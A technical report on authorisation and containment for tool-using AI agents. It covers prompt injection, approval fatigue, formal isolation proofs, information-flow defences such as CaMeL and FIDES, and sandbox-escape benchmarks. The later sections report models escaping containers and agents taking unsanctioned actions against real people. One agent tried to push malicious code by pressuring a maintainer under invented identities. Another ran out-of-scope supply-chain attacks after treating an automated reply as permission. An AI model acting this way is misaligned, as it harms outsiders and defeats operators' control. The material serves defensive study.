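When an agent delegates part of a job to another agent, restrictions on the job may be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent holds a valid payment credential, so the payment service accepts its request. The service can identify the caller but cannot check that the user asked only for a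 summary.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this. The user's request creates an initial grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations, the destinations and how many times agents may delegate the work. Each agent can narrow the grant it passes on but never widen it. The finance agent would then receive a read-only grant, and the monitor would block the payment even though the agent can make payments. Some services cannot enforce such a narrow limit, and CoSAI recommends refusing the action in that case.

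The operator must also be able to withdraw permissions while agents are working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor has stopped. If the system checks permissions only at the start of a task, an agent can keep using a permission that the operator revokes ten minutes later.

A sub-agent's instructions can also make an unauthorised task look authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives its parent's instruction as if it were a user's message. Claude Code's automatic mode therefore checks the task before the parent hands it over, and checks the sub-agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case hostile text hijacked the sub-agent while it worked.

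### A hijacked office assistant

Suppose an assistant reads the week's supplier invoices every Friday and emails a summary to the finance manager. Its operator has given it a token for an employee's whole mailbox and file store, valid for 90 days. The mailbox contains 40,000 messages and the store 12,000 files. The figures are illustrative, and the assistant has no tools except mail and files. One Friday an invoice contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them. It can now:

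1. read any message
2. read any file
3. send email as the employee
4. delete messages
5. forward all new mail to an outside address
6. change or delete files
7. share files through a public link
8. give an attacker a copy of the token, to use from another computer

The operator can shrink this blast radius one control at a time:

| Control added | Actions left | Messages and files within reach | Longest use of a stolen token |
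|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 8 | 52,000 | 90 days |
| Read-only access, plus permission to send mail | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 52,000 | 90 days |
| One invoice folder in the mailbox and one in the file store | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 100 | 90 days |
| One-hour lifetime | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 100 | 1 hour |
| Approval for outgoing mail | 1, 2, 8, and 3 if someone approves | 100 | 1 hour |

Read-only access removes four actions, but the assistant can still read all 52,000 items, so it doesn't protect secrets. Restricting the assistant to the invoice folders protects confidentiality far better. If the mail service cannot limit a token to one folder, a proxy has to enforce the limit. The token's one-hour lifetime does little to stop a hijacked assistant, which can read 100 documents in a few minutes, but it stops anyone from using a stolen token for more than an hour.

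If the harness enforces the approval rule, someone who steals the token can bypass the rule by sending mail from another computer. Cline's approval rule for releases failed to stop its token thief in the same way. If a proxy holds the token and enforces the rule, the assistant has no token to leak, which eliminates action 8.

The hijacked assistant can still read 100 invoices and ask someone to approve a plausible message that contains them. A rule that permits mail only to the finance manager would stop it from emailing the invoices to an outsider, without anyone having to judge the message. The assistant could still replace a supplier's bank details in its summary with the attacker's, and the finance manager might pay the wrong account. No permission can prevent this, because writing the summary is the assistant's job. Someone has to compare the bank details with a record the assistant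 cannot change.

### Separating private data, untrusted content and outward communication

The office assistant can leak invoices because it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A common design rule is never to allow all three in the same session. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that reads no untrusted content can't receive a stranger's instructions, and one that can't send messages out can't send the stranger the data. The rule doesn't depend on detecting the prompt injection.

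But many useful jobs need all three. An agent that answers customers' questions has to read a stranger's message, look up the customer's account and send a reply. The operator can have a person do one of these steps, but then the agent saves less time.

Another option is to split the job between two sessions. The first could read each invoice and return only the supplier's number, the amount and the date, in a fixed format. The second, with access to private records, could then prepare the summary without seeing the invoice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed system that works similarly and keeps only the validated result. But the developer has to decide in advance which details matter, so a supplier's note that an invoice replaces an earlier one would be lost. Data-flow tracking, which records where data came from and controls where it can go,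 can make such separations more precise.

The three elements are also harder to separate than they look. An agent that only fetches web pages can still send data out, because the address it requests can contain the data. CoSAI cites tests in which models in a restricted sandbox were allowed to connect only to the model service, but reached the internet through that service's web search. Saved memory can carry hostile text from one session into another that has private data. The rule also protects only against theft. A hijacked agent that can delete files can do damage without communicating with anyone.

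### Is a human click a boundary or only a record?

An approval prompt works as a boundary if the harness waits for the answer, the person refuses harmful requests, and the action that runs is the one the person approved. Harnesses can reliably wait, but the evidence that people refuse harmful requests is much weaker.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. To learn how users respond to an unsafe request, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring their response, and approving the prompt did not run the command.

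The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after seeing too many. Yet even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with its own product.

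Many developers admit that they do not read permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. They found that 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so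 than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear of more incidents and to click through more prompts.

Yan tested people who do not work in software. In a simulated day, an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject every action allowed 96 of the 238 excessive ones, or 40%. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 30 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding that call, participants still allowed 32% of the excessive actions. Twelve let the assistant read private messages when the task did not require it.

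Another group of 35 people in Yan's study set standing rules in advance. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that reviewed each action individually. Standing rules protected people only when they chose "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Because the rules determined which actions each person was asked about, the two groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable.

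What a prompt shows may matter more than how often it appears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some cases involving both. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes are less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Both findings suggest that people refuse when they have something meaningful to judge, though neither proves that better prompts make people more careful.

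Even a user who carefully decides whether to approve an action may not control all of its effects. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft that tested one product in specially constructed environments, found that an action could have effects beyond those the user had approved.

On this evidence, a user's approval click does not reliably contain a hijacked agent. It often leaves no useful record either, because only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

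Anthropic's alternative is automatic mode, in which a separate model reviews actions that other rules have not allowed. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this is now the starting mode on every plan. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Hostile text in a web page therefore does not reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence the review.

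In the comparison with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so 110 got past both. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

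Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the agent does not need to make such changes, the operator can withhold the production credential instead of relying on review.

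## Mathematical proof and guarantees by design

Human and automated reviewers both approve some dangerous actions, so some engineers try to rule out whole kinds of attack in advance. They can prove mathematically that information crosses the boundary around running code only through permitted channels. They can also design the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine which tools it calls.

### What a proof of isolation states

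Proofs of isolation usually rely on a property called noninterference, which means that changing what happens inside one compartment changes nothing observable in another. Suppose an agent runs in compartment A of a computer, a payroll system runs in compartment B, and the rules allow no information to pass from A to B. Two copies of this computer differ only in what A contains. In one copy the agent runs harmless tests, and in the other it runs an attacker's program. If noninterference holds, B looks the same in both copies after any number of steps.

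In symbols, let s and t be any two states the computer can reach, and let sₙ and tₙ be the states it reaches from them after n steps. Let V(x) be everything B can observe in state x. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every s, t and n:

V(s) = V(t) ⟹ V(sₙ) = V(tₙ)

This means that if B cannot distinguish two states now, it will not be able to distinguish what follows from them, whatever A contains. If B is everything outside a sandbox, this property is the strictest form of containment. Although a single test can disprove the property, no number of tests can prove that it holds for every state and every program.

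A useful agent has to affect something outside its sandbox, so practical versions of the definition permit some channels. These versions require s and t to match in B and in every compartment that is allowed to send information to B during the n steps. The rules can let A send data to a filter, and the filter send data to B, without letting A reach B directly. An operator could use such a rule to force all of an agent's traffic through a proxy. The proof would guarantee that the traffic passes through the proxy, but not that the proxy blocks the right requests.

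### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides a few basic services and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all programs running after start-up were malicious and worked together, and that the attacker knew all the code and settings but not the contents of other compartments. A compartment can hold a whole Linux system, so in principle it could hold an ordinary coding agent.

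The researchers did not work directly from the C code. An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the code behaves only in ways that a simpler, abstract specification allows. If C is the code and S the specification, then for every starting state and sequence of actions:

states C can reach ⊆ states S can reach

Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for S in a form that also holds for any code that satisfies this relation. They first had to remove choices that S left open and a program could observe, because the code might base such a choice on a secret. The work took about 51 person-months, and Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified every step.

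The work also revealed ways information could leak. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one compartment could learn from a deletion whether another still held a reference. The researchers left this behaviour in place and required whoever sets up the system to keep a spare reference that no compartment can delete. The proof therefore applies only to systems set up that way.

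### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought similar methods to a commercial cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small layer of software that separates virtual machines on the company's Graviton5 servers from each other and from the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, claims that AWS has proved three main properties:

- The engine behaves as its specification requires.
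- Operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged.
- A virtual machine's private data stays confidential, apart from information the rules allow out.

The last is a noninterference-style property. Mulligan puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, and slides from AWS (2026) give 330,000 lines of proof. Neither total measures how much of the system the proof covers. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS intends to extend it to all the engine's major security components. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but until they can, customers have to rely on the company's own account.

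Neither proof covers the Linux kernel, gVisor or Firecracker, so an operator whose sandbox depends on one of these cannot cite the proofs as evidence of containment.

### What the proofs leave assumed

A proof of isolation holds only if its assumptions do. Murray and colleagues state theirs in detail, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list in plainer language. The main ones are:

| Area | What the seL4 proof assumes | How the assumption could fail |
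|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts | A new processor has extra registers that the kernel does not clear between compartments |
| Configuration | The compartments match the stated rules, and only the timer can interrupt the processor | An operator gives two compartments access to the same memory by mistake |
| Timing | Attackers learn nothing through channels missing from the model, such as delays | Two compartments share a processor cache, and one infers the other's activity from its own delays |
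| Devices | No device reads or writes memory directly, unless engineers have also verified its driver | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
| Low-level code | About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | A programmer makes an error in this code |

The timing assumption is known to be false. Murray and colleagues explain that a compartment can overrun its turn by making a system call just before the kernel switches to another compartment. The next compartment then starts late and may learn something from the delay. Operators can reduce these leaks, for example by clearing caches at every switch, but this slows the computer. The proof therefore rules out leaks through storage inside the kernel but not through timing.

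The original seL4 proof depended on a correct compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions. That assumption is no longer needed on some processors, where an automatic tool checks the compiler's output. AWS still assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

The seL4 developers consider a complete list of assumptions an advantage, because an evaluator can check a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is a fair point, but someone has to check how each installation is configured.

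### CaMeL on one request

An isolation proof does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing a permitted channel. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts how untrusted text can influence tool calls.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of a CaMeL plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's general channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. An attacker has posted a message there that gives a false address for Bob and tells any agent reading it to send private files to an outsider. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

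1. **Writing the plan.** A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text to that address.
2. **Running it.** Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. **Extracting the address.** A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and has to return an email address. It cannot send any files, but the attacker's text may cause it to return the false address.
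4. **Labelling the result.** The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. The privileged model refers to the address only by a variable name, so no hostile text reaches it.
5. **Checking the call.** Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the call.

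The fixed plan prevents the attacker from adding a call that sends the files, but without the policy the agent would still tell the attacker about the meeting. The policy also blocks the agent from using Bob's real address from the channel, because the label records only where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to supply the address or approve the call.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

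*AgentDojo* is a benchmark for agents that use tools on untrusted data, with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without policy checks. It ran each task three times without an attack, and also ran the tasks with nine different attacks.

| Model and measure | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
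|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: tasks completed, no attack | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed, no attack | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2: attacks resisted | 239 of 240 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5: attacks resisted | 378 of 382 | 357 of 357 |

These results come from one of AgentDojo's four task suites and are not the scores that CaMeL's developers reported for the whole benchmark. CaMeL still used a fixed plan and a quarantined model when policy checks were off, so the comparison shows only the effect of the policy checks, not of the whole defence. The sample is small, and some runs under attack did not finish.

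The design stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. Adding the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues cite, enforces comparable rules and showed a similar drop, from 15 to 8 of 21 messaging tasks completed, when its developers turned its policies on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

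In one banking task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that chose tools according to the file's contents. The program itself was fixed, but whoever had written the file controlled which tools it called, so an attacker could exploit it when policy checks were off.

CaMeL also has no proof comparable to seL4's, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks labels. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and changes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. If the program then sends an email only when the customer is marked as rich, the recipient learns that the balance is high.

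To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. It still allows a program to leak a little information by finishing or failing to finish.

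Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori loses fewer tasks than CaMeL because its plan can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads any. The researchers were testing their own system, but the comparison suggests that much of CaMeL's loss comes from its strict policies rather than the use of labels.

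### How FIDES differs

Microsoft's FIDES also uses labels and a quarantined model, but its main model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, like an ordinary agent, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If a result is less trusted or more secret than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.

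The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later tool calls. For example, the main model can send a colleague a summary of three emails without opening them. A quarantined model writes the summary, and the main model passes it on unread.

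FIDES combines labels cautiously. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both messages gets the label:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

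The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without approval. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody attacked the agent.

A policy can also depend on how much information a value can carry. A quarantined model that can only answer yes or no gives an attacker one bit of influence, so the policy might let that answer affect an action. But one bit is enough to approve a payment, so the operator must decide which questions are safe to ask.

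FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Secret data cannot flow directly into a public message, but an observer may still infer something about it from the tools the agent calls. If an agent emails an accountant only when an account is overdrawn, even an empty email reveals the overdraft. Preventing such leaks would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

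With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policies off, hiding results reduced task completion by 6.3%. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the size of these differences may have changed.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

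CaMeL and FIDES are built to handle many kinds of task, but many agents do only one job, and their developers can use simpler designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. All aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | What hostile text can still do |
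|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support bot links to a customer's last order | Select the wrong listed action, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | An assistant emails today's calendar to a manager | Change the content of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer | An agent finds invoices among many files | Get its own file classed as an invoice |
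| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | An agent extracts an address and writes to it | Change the extracted address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data | CaMeL | Change values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | A sales bot looks up car prices | Influence the search, but not the wording of the offer |

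The map-reduce pattern resembles the two-session design for the invoice assistant in the previous section. If a separate model reads each invoice, one invoice cannot change how the assistant reads the others, but it can still contain a false amount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on current kinds of language models, and they recommend restricting what an agent can do. A company that needs a support bot may lose little from such restrictions. A coding agent is harder to restrict, because developers use it for tasks nobody listed in advance.

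### Successors and products in 2026

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent research has converged on enforcing rules outside the model instead of training the model to refuse. Several systems that do this reportedly stop nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, although attackers who adapt to a defence are a harder test.

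Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each call only when the agent is about to make it, so the agent might analyse an alert for a long time before the policy stops it. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan in advance for a rule such as:

Always(disconnected ⟹ approved)

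If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the model, which can then repair the plan. It can also require that a plan eventually do something, such as close an incident ticket, a kind of rule that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together. When one agent passes a value to another, the value keeps its label, so a policy can still depend on the value's source. This partly addresses the loss of restrictions when agents delegate work. But the evaluation used only a trivial policy, so it does not show how many tasks stricter policies would block.

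Microsoft has begun to put FIDES into products. In May 2026, it announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support, but only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server.

That server can label content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. If an agent reads a stranger's issue and then a private file, the policy stops the agent from posting publicly. The labels are approximate, since a private project may contain text that an employee copied from a stranger.

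### Where the guarantees stop

The interpreter enforces whatever policy the operator wrote, even if that policy is wrong. In Agent Framework, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a tool that reads strangers' email gets no warning that the protection is missing. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead.

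Developers can also set the framework to turn a blocked call into an approval prompt. The guarantee then depends on a person's answer, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands. Microsoft expects its prompts to work better because they appear less often and can show where the data came from.

The guarantees also cover only some sources of compromise. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee does not cover poisoned MCP descriptions. They also note that a model can misread a request even when all its data is trusted. For example, it might go beyond the request and write a plan that deletes a backup, and the labels would not reveal the error.

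An attack can use false data that contains no instruction. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a false payment request, and the agent followed the user's instructions correctly. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had reported the same weakness. As with the altered bank details in the invoice example, only an independent check would catch the false payment without blocking genuine ones.

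Some tasks cannot have a fixed plan at all. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the set of possible data an agent might find, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d. One fixed sequence can serve every case only if:

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

At least one sequence of actions must work whatever the data turns out to be. Forwarding the three latest emails meets this condition, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. If strangers can add items to that list, the operator must either let their text influence the agent's actions or require approval for those actions.

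Finally, a proof covers a model of the system, and an installation may include parts the model leaves out. CaMeL, for example, tracks labels inside its interpreter, but an ordinary program outside restarts the interpreter after a failure. Garby and colleagues point out that each failed attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked it. An attacker who can cause enough retries could recover a whole secret, one bit at a time. The theorem by Garby and colleagues has a similar limit, because it assumes that all data sources are part of the program.

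A verified kernel would not have prevented the Cline compromise either. The attack likely went through a permitted shared cache, so it would not have needed to break any isolation.

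## Controlled attacks on sandboxes and agents

Most agents run in sandboxes that nobody has proved secure, so their operators rely on tests. In a controlled attack, researchers give an agent a goal it can reach only by crossing a boundary and record whether it succeeds. One success shows that the boundary can fail. If the agent doesn't cross, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the skill, time or willingness to do so.

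### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a language model can break out of a container. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the benchmark and describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 18 tasks has a deliberate weakness of a known kind. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in a container's settings or runtime, and six are in the kernel or the way a container shares it.

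The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine and put a file with a secret phrase on that machine, outside the container. A model that escaped the container would reach the virtual machine but not the researchers' own systems. The model could run commands in the container, usually with administrator rights. The researchers told it to escape, but not which weakness it could use. A run counted as a success only if the model submitted the exact phrase.

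A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional would need. The first nine models had five runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The researchers later gave newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens per run.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
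| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 84% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the strongest of the first models, escaped in about half their runs. Marchand and colleagues write that no model succeeded at level 4 or 5, but their full results list two successes for Opus 4.5 on one level-5 task. Opus 4.5 had found an unintended way to complete that task during development, which may explain the discrepancy.

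The paper also gives three overall success figures for Opus 4.5, all consistent with the same results. The model succeeded 44 times, which is 49% of the 90 planned runs and 52% of the 84 runs in the full results. It solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%, although the paper calls this a share of runs.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, weeks after AISI introduced the benchmark. The model solved every task at least once, which the paper compares with 56% of tasks for Opus 4.5. The difference in success rate per run is smaller, at 84% compared with 52%. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens, so its higher score reflects both a better model and a larger token budget.

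In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview made its own sandbox unresponsive. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. But across the newer models, 18 crashes disabled the whole virtual machine. On a shared host, such a crash would also stop every other container, so it would affect things outside the sandbox even if the agent never read a file there.

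### What the scores depend on

For the first models, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so a model that fails with one budget may succeed with a larger one. Many runs cost only about $1.

A low score can also mean that the model declined to try. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. It used refusal language in about 46% of its runs, and in 92% of its failed runs it gave up before using all its tokens. The container may not have stopped it in those runs, and an attacker with a more persuasive prompt might have got further.

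During development, models found four unintended routes, two of which relied on default login details for the virtual machine. The researchers had assumed that the planted weakness was the only way out, so a model could reach the secret without breaking the container. They closed these routes before the final tests. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats this as a sign that gaps appear easily even when security-conscious teams design the container.

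The benchmark measures how well models exploit known weaknesses in an environment with no monitoring or intrusion detection. It excludes escapes from the virtual machine. According to AISI, every successful breakout in the first results used a previously disclosed flaw.

### Tests without a planted weakness

AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with access to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

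The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security staff were there to respond to alarms. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first taking over the outer machines, which AISI had believed they would have to do. The results therefore show only what the models could do from inside the network.

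Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software. But the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category.

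Neither test targeted an agent's sandbox, so neither provides an escape rate. But they weaken the argument that models can only reuse published attacks and that a fully patched sandbox is therefore safe.

### Agents with live internet access

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to find a piece of protected data. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block hacking. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits. The prompt did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

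AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

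The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. AISI had intentionally allowed internet traffic from the sandbox, but the assumption that agents would use the connection only to help them attack the simulated network was wrong. AISI had considered the risk of other uses acceptable with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It is now adding narrower network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

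Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but this is not a general rate of misbehaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and other material on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI remains unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

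### A simulated supply-chain attack

AISI then built a simulation in which agents could attempt similar attacks without touching live systems. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, as the intruder did with Cline. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside a security test's defined scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

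AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval step that encourages every request therefore can't be relied on to stop an attack.

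OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI's result. Both could be true, because OpenAI drew on a simulation of its staff's coding work, while AISI set a security task with the classifiers off. Completing a supply-chain attack also takes considerable skill, so a more capable model could complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to attempt them.

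AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. The measured rate will be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and could be too high if it attacks simulated targets because it believes nobody can be hurt. Agents can learn a lot about where they are running. When AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform in April 2026, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's countermeasures.

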